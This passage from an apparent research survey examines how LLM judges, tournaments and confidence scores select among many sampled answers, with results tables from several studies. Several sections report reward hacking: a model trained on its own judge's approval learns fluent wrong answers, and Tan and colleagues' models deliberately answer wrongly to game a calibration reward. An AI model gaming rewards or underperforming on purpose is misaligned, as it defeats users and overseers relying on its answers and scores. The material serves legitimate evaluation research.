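Giving judges stated criteria doesn't always help. Judging by separate aspects gave Guan and Du's tournaments their largest gain, but judges can still be swayed by features the criteria exclude. Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to assess only the formatting rules and ignore length, and the judges still preferred wordy answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, self-preference was 1.22 places with five stated criteria and 1.26 without them.

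*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests countering length bias more directly, by cutting off both answers at 120% of the shorter one's length. That could work for chatbot replies, but it would often remove the end of a longer mathematical solution, where the final answer is.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets the judge abstain and guarantees an error rate for the verdicts it does give. It shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities the judge assigns to each answer. An average near one half means the judge is unsure or its preference changes with the order. SCOPE then uses pairs with known labels to decide how sure the judge must be to give a verdict. For a 10% error target, each accepted correct verdict adds 0.1 to a score, each accepted error subtracts 0.9, and SCOPE picks the loosest threshold that gives a score of at least 1. A hundred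 accepted verdicts can therefore include at most nine errors.

On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on 24.5% of pairs when it had to judge them all. With the threshold, it judged only 54% of the pairs and was wrong on 9.8% of those. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 25%. On RewardBench, where the pairs are easier, the Llama model judged 94%.

A knockout tournament must still advance one answer when the judge abstains. Using both orders, the Llama model was right on 76.7% of all MT-Bench pairs, including about 61% of those it would have skipped. Deciding the skipped pairs by coin flip would lower overall accuracy to about 72%. Abstaining helps only if a more accurate method decides those pairs, such as a stronger judge or a program that runs the code.

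The guarantee also holds only on average across pairs, and only if new pairs resemble the labelled ones. Later rounds of a tournament break that condition, because the wrong answers still in it have already beaten other candidates. If the judge prefers a long, confident wrong answer in both orders, the average probability is far from one half, so the verdict passes the threshold. Badshah and colleagues list such differences between new and labelled pairs among the method's limits, along with its need for the judge's token probabilities.

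## What larger pools do when a judge chooses

Researchers can test whether larger pools help or hurt by having a judge choose from pools of different sizes and checking its choices against the gold measure. So far, larger pools have helped in some tests and hurt in others.

### Approval without accuracy

Zhou, whose three-judge panel appeared earlier, built a hidden check for this purpose. A program compares the model's final answer to each question with a known answer that the judge never sees and training never uses. The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct.

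In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, a small Qwen model learned to write answers that it would itself approve. On 1,319 test questions, its approval rate rose while its accuracy stayed at about 20%, which widened the gap between the two from 51 points to 74.

The wrong answers had become more convincing. They had clean structure and faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average, so a preference for length can't explain the change. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers for being correct and kept everything else the same. The gap stayed flat and accuracy rose by about three points, which suggests that the judge's approval caused the change, not the training method.

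The gap has a ceiling. Let a be the generator's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge's pass rate is a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f, and subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − a·m ≤ 1 − a.

At an accuracy of 21%, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy can't exceed 79 points, and training brought it to 74. When the same model could reason at length, on a variant of the problems, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, it was right 89% of the time and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. The judge's acceptance rate can therefore overstate accuracy most on questions the generator usually gets wrong.

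### Best-of-16 on programming problems

Zhou found the same gap without any training. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems, with hidden unit tests as the gold measure. The model then accepted or rejected each program, and the selector picked at random among the accepted ones. The gap grew from 20 points with one program per problem to 59 points with 16, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

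Part of that widening comes from pool size alone. A pool of 16 nearly always contains a program the judge will accept, so the judge's approval of the winner climbs towards 100% however poor its judgment. It is more telling that sixteen times as many programs raised accuracy by only about two points. A judge can help only on problems where the pool contains both working and broken programs, so the gain may be small partly because this small model always or never solves some of the problems.

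Zhou then had other judges assess the same 1,920 programs, some with a strict instruction and some with a lenient one. The table gives the gap in percentage points at N = 16. A negative gap means the judge approved fewer of the selected programs than actually worked.

| Judge | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (the generator itself) | 58.8 | not given |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | not given |
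| Gemma-3-12B | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −10.6 | 72.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9.4 | 15.5 |

Llama's two results come from the same judge reading the same programs. In a related test on programs from the same generator, the judge rejected every wrong program and 90% of the correct ones under a strict prompt, but accepted 92% of the wrong ones and 97% of the correct ones under a more lenient prompt. Neither prompt separated correct programs from wrong ones well, and when a judge accepts nearly everything, the choice among accepted programs is close to random. The gap therefore measures how much a judge's approval overstates quality, and a small gap doesn't prove that the judge chooses well.

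### Why three model families weren't enough

The panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges in the GSM8K experiment accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. Separately, Qwen accepted 91%, Llama 57% and Gemma 92%, so the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. If the judges' verdicts had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47%. The 55% came from the most favourable of three training runs, which averaged 65%.

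Zhou attributes this to the judges' shared response to plausibility. Training the model with the panel's approval as the reward raised the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. For a larger Qwen judge not used in training, the share rose from 56% to 85%. Shared errors also limit juries choosing between two answers, but the problem is worse here because training rewarded the model for wrong answers that the panel accepted.

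### Making the judge answer first

Making the Qwen judge commit to an answer first, the remedy described earlier, cut its false acceptance rate from 71.9% to 1.2% on a subset of 128 questions, even though the judge could see the candidate answer throughout. The judge with the 71.9% rate already had instructions to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain.

When the judge answers independently, its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The judge that was only told to recompute had a false acceptance rate ten times that limit, which means its solutions relied on the candidate's.

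The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on the LiveCodeBench pool, where each judge first had to sketch its own algorithm. The table again gives the gap in points at N = 16.

| Judge | Assesses the program directly | Commits to its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | not given | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | not given | 22.5 |

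The smallest judge got worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved, but its gap grew from zero for a single program to 23 points for the best of 16, so larger pools still contained programs that it overrated.

On GSM8K the judge alone solved 93% of the problems, while the candidates were right 20% of the time. With such a judge, it makes more sense to return the judge's own answer. When the judge and generator are about equally capable, accepting only candidates that match a freshly written answer is much like adding one more vote to the pool, so it has the same weakness as voting when one wrong answer keeps recurring.

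### A judge that ranks questions better than answers

Zhou's judges mostly failed to pick better answers from the pool. Landesberg's point that grades can track quality across questions, but not among answers to the same one, suggests a reason that ordinary checks on a judge would miss. Take two questions with two answers each:

| Answer | True quality | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, answer A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
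| Easy question, answer B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hard question, answer C | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hard question, answer D | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The correlation between grade and quality across all four answers is 0.97. But within each question the judge grades the worse answer higher, so best-of-2 returns it both times.

Real judges are less extreme. In the Chatbot Arena test described at the start, GPT-5's grades captured only 21% of the possible gain from choosing one answer in four. Their correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within a prompt. About four-fifths of the variation in the labels was between prompts. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different grades, so two answers to the same prompt got identical grades two times in three.

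Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on up to 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns are almost equal, as a simple model would predict. If grades and quality both follow bell curves within a question, picking the answer with the top grade captures a share of the possible gain equal to the within-question correlation, whatever the size of the pool. As in Gao and colleagues' example of normally distributed noise, a mediocre judge then misses much of the gain possible from a larger pool, but enlarging the pool never makes its picks worse on average.

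Benchmarks that include obviously bad answers hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the gain rose to 67%, but the judge ranked the good answers no better than before.

The four answers in the main test came from different models and prompts, and the reference labels are only a stand-in for quality. Two smaller tests come closer to ordinary best-of-N. On 512 MATH problems with answers marked right or wrong, grades captured 32% of the gain from choosing among four. In a pilot with only 24 prompts, where one Llama model wrote all four answers, GPT-4.1-mini captured 2%.

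### One sound report among several flawed ones

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a report. They copied runs by strong agents and had a model plant one flaw in each copy, such as a fabricated finding or a citation that doesn't support its claim. A pointwise judge passed if it graded the original higher than the flawed copy. The best judge did so on 46% of pairs with flawed reasoning, 55% with flawed tool use and 48% with flawed reports. Ties counted as failures, so scores below 50% don't mean that the judge did worse than a coin flip.

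Accuracy dropped when the judge had to grade the original above four to seven flawed copies instead of one. The drop was larger for agents' step-by-step records than for finished reports. Some drop is unavoidable, since the original has to beat every copy. The test also differs from sampling, where a larger pool brings more good answers as well as more bad ones. But it isolates the effect of adding subtly flawed candidates, each of which gives the judge another chance to prefer the flawed one or see no difference.

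### Gains that kept growing up to 40 candidates

The clearest evidence on the other side is *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), which sampled 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers to each of 400 medical and scientific questions that have no single correct answer. A pointwise judge graded every answer from 0 to 100, and the selector returned the one with the highest grade. The selected answer beat a single sample in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and pool size, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 answers and 17.2 with 40.

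These judges gained 2.2 times as much from pools of 40 answers as from pools of 4, with no sign of a peak. That is about what the bell-curve model predicts. The best of 40 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 4 lies 1.03 above it, so a judge that is equally good at every pool size should gain 2.1 times as much at 40.

However, the judges were given the rubric for each question, a weighted list of what a good answer should contain. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the selected answers item by item against the same rubric, and its grades served as the gold measure. If judge and grader shared a mistake, such as crediting an answer for a point it only hinted at, selecting for that mistake would count as a gain. One of the two judges was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family as the grader. The judges may well have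 found better answers in the larger pools, and a rubric is a sensible way to help them, but most users don't have one for each question.

The pools may also have been too small to show a fall. A persuasive wrong answer that turns up once in 100 samples would appear in only a third of 40-sample pools.

### Where correct answers are rare, judges are worse

Studies with an answer key avoid the problem of using a model as the grader. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an answer key for about 15,000 hard multiple-choice questions. The judge read a whole pool of solutions at once and ranked them, rather than scoring them one at a time or comparing them in pairs. It was not told how common each answer was. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the solutions and, in the main experiment, also ranked them.

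They measured the chance that the judge ranks a random correct solution above a random wrong one from the same pool. A judge that guesses would score 0.5. When nearly all the generator's attempts were wrong, the judge scored below 0.5. Its score rose with the share of correct attempts and was halfway to its maximum when about 15% of them were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, it reached the halfway point at 29% correct for multiple-choice questions and 37% for open ones.

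When a model seldom answers a question correctly, its wrong solutions are also harder to distinguish from right ones. The scarcity of correct solutions in a pool doesn't explain this pattern, which persisted when Ji and colleagues showed the judge exactly two correct and six wrong solutions on every question.

This matters for the knockout theorem, which treats p_gen and p_comp as separate quantities. The worked example paired a p_gen of 0.1 with a p_comp of 0.7, but p_comp may tend to be much lower on questions where p_gen is 0.1. If so, the questions that most need a large pool are also the most likely to fall outside the guarantee. Ji and colleagues measured rankings, not pairwise verdicts, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a tournament.

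They also varied the pool from 2 to 16 candidates on up to 11,241 questions and compared the judge's top-ranked answer with a majority vote. The judge led by 13.5 points with 2 candidates and by less than one point with 14. With 16, it was 0.3 points behind, which is within the margin of error. The lead can shrink without the judge getting worse, because voting improves as the pool grows. With two candidates, a vote is no better than picking one at random, but with sixteen, a correct answer can win a plurality.

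In pools of eight, majority voting was right 63.8% of the time and the judge's first choice 69.0%. Combining the two, by giving more weight to the votes of candidates the judge ranked higher, raised accuracy to about 71%. Kang and colleagues' rank-weighted vote works the same way but ranks candidates by the generator's confidence, and it gained less than a point over voting. The comparison probably overstates the judge's advantage, because Ji and colleagues prompted the generator to consider a different option on each attempt. This spreads out the answers and probably makes plain voting less accurate than it would be on ordinary samples.

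### Pairwise judges on known answers

The evidence so far provides little information about tournaments, because Zhou's judges, Zhang and colleagues' judges and those in the REFLECT test all assessed one answer at a time. Landesberg's main results also come from judging answers one at a time, but he had judges compare answers directly too.

On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5's separate grades captured 21% of the possible gain from choosing the better answer, and its direct comparisons captured 61%. The 500 pairs that included an obviously bad answer inflate both figures. The separate grades tied on 60% of the pairs. Where they tied and one answer was labelled better, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

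Comparison lost that advantage when Landesberg ran a full round-robin among four answers, the format a user of best-of-N would need.

| Judge | Prompts | Separate grades | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26% of the possible gain | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 80% | 69% |

These samples are small, and GPT-5's 80% is nearly four times what its separate grades captured on the full set, so the exact figures are not very reliable. In a looser analysis of 3,741 prompts, which pieced rankings together from whatever comparisons were available, comparison did better, 51% to 21%. Landesberg concludes that the benefit depends on the model and the setting.

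Mathematical proofs provide better gold labels, because people can check them. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges, all former contestants at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, marked more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. Two judges marking the same proof agreed 90% of the time. A single attempt produced a correct proof 26% of the time. Standard best-of-N selection raised this to 36%, and a ranking method based on comparisons raised it to 47%. This is the best result for comparison-based selection measured against human marks.

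Later work on proofs hasn't consistently reproduced this result. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), both a knockout and a round-robin picked better proofs than the average, but a strong pointwise grader did better than both at every pool size. The round-robin seemed as though it might keep improving beyond 16 proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) compared a round-robin with the average of 32 separate gradings per proof, using two strong open models on two sets of proofs. Neither method was consistently better. A pointwise judge with a careful prompt and repeated grades therefore seems able to get much of the benefit of comparison, probably because averaging breaks the ties that hurt pointwise judging in Landesberg's test.

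Few studies have run a tournament on a large pool of answers to problems with known solutions. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy on GPQA rise with up to 64 candidates, and Guan and Du saw accuracy mostly rise with up to 16. *GenSelect* (2025) also used up to 64 candidates, on contest mathematics, in a knockout where the judge chooses among several solutions in each match, which takes fewer rounds than comparing pairs. Samadi and colleagues ranked far more programs, but they could submit 50 per problem, so they did not have to pick just one.

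None of these results rules out the possibility that persuasive wrong answers lower accuracy in larger pools. In the earlier calculation with one vote per pair, accuracy starts to fall only above about 64 candidates, so results that show accuracy rising up to that size fit either possibility. A knockout tournament run on the same questions with 64, 256 and 1,024 candidates would distinguish them, with answers scored against a key and questions grouped by how often the generator gets them right.

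## Whether confidence tracks correctness as samples multiply

Even if correct answers get higher confidence scores on average, most of the very highest scores can still go to wrong answers. When the pool of samples is large, the selected answer comes from among those highest scores.

### Two groups with different spreads

Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are correct and half are wrong, and confidence scores follow a bell curve in each group. The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. A random correct answer then gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one 61% of the time.

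The wider spread puts more wrong answers at both extremes. In each group, 15.9% of answers score above 1.5. Above any higher threshold, wrong answers are more common. For example, 2.3% of them score above 3, compared with 0.6% of correct answers. As the pool grows, the top score rises into this range.

| Candidates (N) | Median top score | Most confident candidate is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 50% |
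| 2 | 1.0 | 55% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 55% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 16 | 2.4 | 44% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 28% |
| 256 | 3.9 | 14% |
| 1,024 | 4.5 | 5% |

With eight candidates, the method does no better than taking the first answer, and with more than eight it does worse, even though on average half the candidates in each pool are correct.

The fall comes from the unequal spreads. If both groups had a spread of 1 and the means stayed the same, the most confident candidate would be right more and more often as the pool grew. AUROC, the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one, doesn't distinguish these cases. It is 0.61 here, and it would also be 0.61 for two groups with spreads of 1 and means 0.39 apart, where extra candidates always help. So the AUROC of 0.61 that Iwase and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-120B's self-certainty doesn't show on its own whether accuracy would rise or fall in a pool of 1,000.

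### What collects at the top

Several kinds of text earn high probabilities without being right.

- Repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research in which text improved as its perplexity fell, up to a point, and then got much worse.
- Unfinished answers. Some samples stop early or ramble without reaching a conclusion. Fewer than 2% of the Llama model's answers to the easiest MATH problems did this, and Kang and colleagues put the rest down to the model's limited ability. If so, these answers are most common on hard questions, which are the ones that call for large pools.
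- Stock phrasing. In a long answer's average, routine algebra and boilerplate can hide the step where the answer goes wrong.
- Repeated misconceptions. In Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a model answered multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. Where it gave the same wrong answer every time, every confidence measure stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89.

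A program can filter out answers that repeat themselves or lack a conclusion before ranking the rest. Answers based on misconceptions are harder to filter out, because the model writes them as fluently as correct ones.

### Whether the scores follow the reasoning

Fluent wrong answers would do less harm if confidence scores dropped when the reasoning broke down. To test whether they do, Kim and Kim damaged the reasoning before computing the score. They sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on five benchmarks: MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and two logic tests, LogiQA and AR-LSAT. They then selected the answer with the highest score. They report accuracy averaged over three confidence scores: self-certainty, log-likelihood and entropy.

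Masking hid the earlier steps of a solution, so the model scored each step from the question alone. A stricter version hid the question too. Other tests shuffled the order of the steps or computed the score with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. If the scores depended on how each step follows from the last, these changes should have made the selector much worse. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

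| Model and benchmark | Intact | Steps masked | Steps and question masked | Steps shuffled | Scored by small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, average of five | 48.7 | 49.4 | 48.3 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
| Llama, average of five | 29.1 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Phi, average of five | 31.9 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 33.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, GPQA Diamond | 42.9 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama, GPQA Diamond | 25.9 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 24.5 | 28.2 |
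| Phi, GPQA Diamond | 24.9 | 26.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 24.7 |

The averages barely move, and Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly measure surface fluency. GPQA Diamond is the main exception, with falls of up to 3.9 points for Qwen and Llama. A fall of that size is about eight questions, so some of it could be chance.

Their results also appear to contain a copying error. In the text, they report that masking lowers Phi's score by about seven points, from an intact average of 38.8%. But four of Phi's five intact figures in that comparison are identical to Qwen's, and the shuffling and small-model tests give different intact figures for Phi. With those other figures, which the table above uses, masking doesn't hurt Phi at all, so correcting the error would strengthen their conclusion.

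The reported accuracies are also inconsistent, which weakens the evidence. In the main results, Qwen3-8B solves 94% of MATH-500 but only 36% of GSM8K, which is far easier. The appendix gives about 96% for GSM8K, which is much more plausible, and it also shows larger effects from shuffling the steps or using the small scorer. With self-certainty as the selector, shuffling lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.2% to 46.2%, and the small scorer lowered Qwen's on AR-LSAT from 85.7% to 75.2%. Averaged over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 57.3% with shuffled steps and to 56.2% with the small scorer.

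Whether those falls are small depends on how much the score was contributing. If it carried no information, damaging it would not lower accuracy. Kim and Kim give the accuracy of a random pick only for Phi on GPQA Diamond, where it is 23.9%. Confidence raised that to 24.9%, so there was only one point to lose. They ran two further tests, rewording each step and cutting solutions short, only with Qwen on MATH-500, where almost any choice is right.

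Much of the information in the scores seems to come from individual steps, since a scorer given one step at a time chooses nearly as well. It's less clear that the logic has no effect on them. With ten samples per question, the experiment can't show what happens among the highest-scoring answers in a large pool.

Kim and Kim propose subtracting the part of the score that comes from isolated steps:

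R_causal = R − αR̂,

where R is the ordinary score, R̂ is the score with the steps masked and α is a weight, set at 0.5. With self-certainty as R, this raised average accuracy from 38.7% to 39.1%, mostly through a gain of 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond. It does respond more to damage, as intended. The small scorer lowered its average by 4.0 points, against 2.2 for plain self-certainty.

The gain is doubtful. In the appendix's comparison of α values, all three models were less accurate at 0.5 than at 0, which is plain self-certainty. Qwen scored 83.0% against 83.4%, Llama 45.9% against 47.1%, and Phi 44.8% against 45.2%. The method also needs extra computation, because the scorer has to read every step again on its own.

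### Asking the model how sure it is

A user without access to token probabilities can ask the model for its confidence. One method, P(True), shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability the model gives to "true".

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, tested P(True) on 128 answers from Qwen3-1.7B to each of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and combining it with a better signal did worse than using the better signal alone. They suspect reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers during training, because other researchers have found that it makes a model's confidence less reliable. The model is very small and they sampled with a lot of randomness, so a large model sampled with less randomness may do better.

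Agreement between samples worked better. Sakai and colleagues split the 128 answers into 16 groups of eight, and each group voted for its most common answer. A group whose members disagreed kept only part of its vote and passed the rest to groups with similar reasoning. This scored 42.2%, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote among the groups and a ceiling of 44.7%. Each group's own vote counts for at most one, so no single answer can win by having an extreme score.

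Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The models rated every option, which appeared either as their own reply or as a suggestion from the user. They were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". The effect varied a lot, and Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentage rose by only 1.5 points.

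Attributing the answer to the user reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. The bias matters less for choosing among candidates when one model writes them all, as with a judge's preference for its own writing. It still does harm if it pushes confidence in nearly every answer so close to 100% that the scores are hard to tell apart, or if a user accepts only answers above a fixed confidence threshold.

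Stated confidence can stay near the maximum regardless of accuracy. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared questions that have one right answer with questions that have several. Llama-3.1-70B stated an average confidence of 95% on questions with one right answer, where it got 48% right, and 92% on questions with six, where it got 62% right.

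Measures based on agreement fell much further, from 51% to 36%, while accuracy rose. Wang and colleagues explain this with a question about over-the-counter headache drugs. Of 20 samples, six are acetaminophen, twelve are ibuprofen and two are wrong. Eighteen are right, but acetaminophen appears to have only 30% support.

A selector can miss the right answer when the correct samples are split among several different answers. Suppose a model gives each of six right answers 12% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. It is right in 72% of its samples, but a majority vote over a large pool returns the wrong answer. Scoring each final answer by its probability would lead to the same choice.

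### Reading the model's hidden state

A model may hold information about its own correctness that it doesn't state. Xi and colleagues looked for this information with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from the network's internal activity whether the model is about to answer correctly. They trained the probe on the model's answers to 10,000 trivia questions.

The probe measured confidence well. On new questions from the same trivia set, its estimates differed from Qwen3-14B's actual accuracy by 1.5 points on average, compared with about 18 for the model's stated confidence. But using the probe to select answers worked little better than a vote.

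| Candidates (N) | Highest probe score | Majority vote | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.8% | 76.8% | 86.0% |
| 32 | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |

Doubling the pool added a correct answer for another 1.9% of the questions, but the probe's accuracy didn't change. With 32 candidates, the probe beat the vote in three of the eight pairings of question set and model and lost in five, mostly by small margins. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Qwen's pools contained a correct answer 24.6% of the time, and the probe picked one 7.4% of the time.

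Xi and colleagues trace this to what the probe has learned. The probe is good at identifying which questions the model can answer, but when they compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC was about 0.65, no better than counting how often each answer occurred. Landesberg found the same weakness in judges.

They also trained a model to state the probe's estimates as its own confidence. With 16 candidates, a vote weighted by that confidence was right 1.3 points more often than the most confident answer, and about as often as a plain vote. This matches Kang and colleagues' results, where confidence helped more as a weight on votes than as the sole basis for choosing.

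Probes need labelled training data and access to the model's internals, so they lose much of the convenience of confidence scores. *Beyond Logits* proposes a version that needs no training and measures how strongly the model's internal state changes as it writes. When the reasoning succeeds, those changes tend to be concentrated in fewer places.

### How much of this self-certainty avoids

However, Kang and colleagues chose self-certainty because it resisted several of these failures in their tests and kept improving as the number of candidates grew to 64.

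Kim and Kim's appendix gives this some support. With the reasoning intact, selecting by self-certainty gave a correct answer 58.6% of the time on average, against 57.3% for log-likelihood and 57.0% for entropy. Of the three, self-certainty also held up best when Kim and Kim cut solutions short. The other two scores did worse when computed over more of the text, which fits a bias toward long, predictable passages.

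The rise in accuracy up to 64 candidates is also evidence that the spreads are less unequal than in the example above, at least for most of the questions Kang and colleagues used. A smaller difference is still possible. If wrong answers had a spread of 1.1 instead of 1.5, accuracy would peak at roughly 100 candidates and then decline, so a test that stops at 64 would show only the rise.

Self-certainty does not protect against misconceptions either, and its advantage depends on the model. If a model tends to be more confident when it is wrong, as Ministral3-14B does, its most confident candidate gets worse as soon as the pool starts to grow.

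### Training a model to raise its own confidence

Training a model on its own confidence shows what happens when confidence is optimized further than any practical pool of samples allows. The early results in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* were good, apart from the padding exploit. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for a model rewarded for correct answers. On LiveCodeBench programming problems, which neither model had trained on, the confidence-trained model improved from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the other didn't improve.

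*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, including self-certainty, entropy and agreement between samples. With every one of them, accuracy rose and then fell as training continued. The paper's theory is that all these rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps on questions where those preferences are right and entrenches mistakes where they are wrong. Self-certainty was among the slowest to break down, but the timing depended mostly on the model, and careful tuning didn't prevent the decline. Training on a small set of problems avoided it, even when the model's initial preferences on them were all wrong.

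The collapsed models resemble the text at the top of a large pool. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* measured this on programming tasks, where the contrast with ordinary training is plain. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports these figures after 100 training steps, with a range where it tested several confidence rewards:

| | Near the start | Rewarded for confidence | Rewarded for correct programs |
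|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answer, in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

Self-certainty and repetition rose together, and answers shrank to about a seventh of their length or less. The reward had favoured short answers regardless of the problem's difficulty. Kang and colleagues had found that length didn't affect self-certainty in ordinary samples, but this no longer held once training began to exploit the score.

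Like the padded answers, text this degenerate may be very rare among ordinary samples. But these results show that self-certainty is highest for short, repetitive text, so its resistance to repetition is limited.

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence can backfire too. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and Motani (2026) describe models that learn to answer wrongly on purpose to make their stated confidence accurate, which they call confidence reward hacking. Suppose a model states a confidence c and earns 1 − (1 − c)² if its answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. On a question it gets right 60% of the time, its best honest policy is to state 0.6, which earns 0.76 on average. Giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0 earns 1. An extra reward of 1 for each correct answer removes this incentive on every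 question. Tan and colleagues found this hacking on practical datasets when the reward allowed it, but not when the reward was designed to rule it out.

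## Comparisons at equal compute

Most of the experiments described so far gave every selector the same number of candidates, which favours any selector that uses a judge. A majority vote over 32 answers takes 32 model calls, while a knockout over the same answers, with four comparisons per match, takes 156. The user could have used those 156 calls for a vote over 156 answers, so the knockout is worth using only if it beats that larger vote.

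### What 160 calls buy

The table shows how each of five selectors divides a budget of 160 calls. The last two columns give the oracle ceiling (the chance that the pool contains a correct answer) for an easier and a harder question.

| Selector | Answers | Judging calls | Ceiling if p_gen = 0.1 | Ceiling if p_gen = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote or confidence score | 160 | 0 | nearly 100% | 80% |
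| Pointwise judge, four grades per answer | 32 | 128 | 97% | 28% |
| League, four opponents per answer | 32 | 128 | 97% | 28% |
| Knockout, four comparisons per match | 32 | 124 | 97% | 28% |
| Round-robin, four comparisons per pair | 9 | 144 | 61% | 9% |

The round-robin does badly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the pool.

Voting has the highest best-case accuracy but often can't reach it. On the question with p_gen = 0.1, a vote over 160 samples is almost always right if each wrong answer makes up only 1% of samples, but it is right only about 1% of the time if one wrong answer makes up 20%. The knockout doesn't depend on how often an answer recurs. If the judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the recursion gives a knockout over 32 candidates a 59% chance of being right in both cases. So the better way to use 160 calls depends on whether the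 model keeps making the same mistake, which the user usually doesn't know.

### Tokens and waiting time

Calls also differ in how much compute they use. For each comparison, the judge reads two whole answers, and a careful judge may write as much as the generator did. Suppose writing one answer takes 1 unit of compute and reading a token takes a fifth as much as writing one. Reading two answers then takes 0.4 units, and writing the verdict adds compute in proportion to its length. The table recalculates the compute used by the four judged selectors in these units.

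| Selector | One-word verdicts | Verdicts as long as an answer | Verdicts twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise judge, 32 answers | 58 | 186 | 314 |
| League, 32 answers | 83 | 211 | 339 |
| Knockout, 32 answers | 82 | 206 | 330 |
| Round-robin, 9 answers | 67 | 211 | 355 |

If we measured compute by counting calls, all four would come to about 160. That is roughly twice the compute used by a tournament with one-word verdicts and half that used by one whose judge reasons at length. The compute saved by one-word verdicts isn't worth it if they are less accurate, as Chen and colleagues found.

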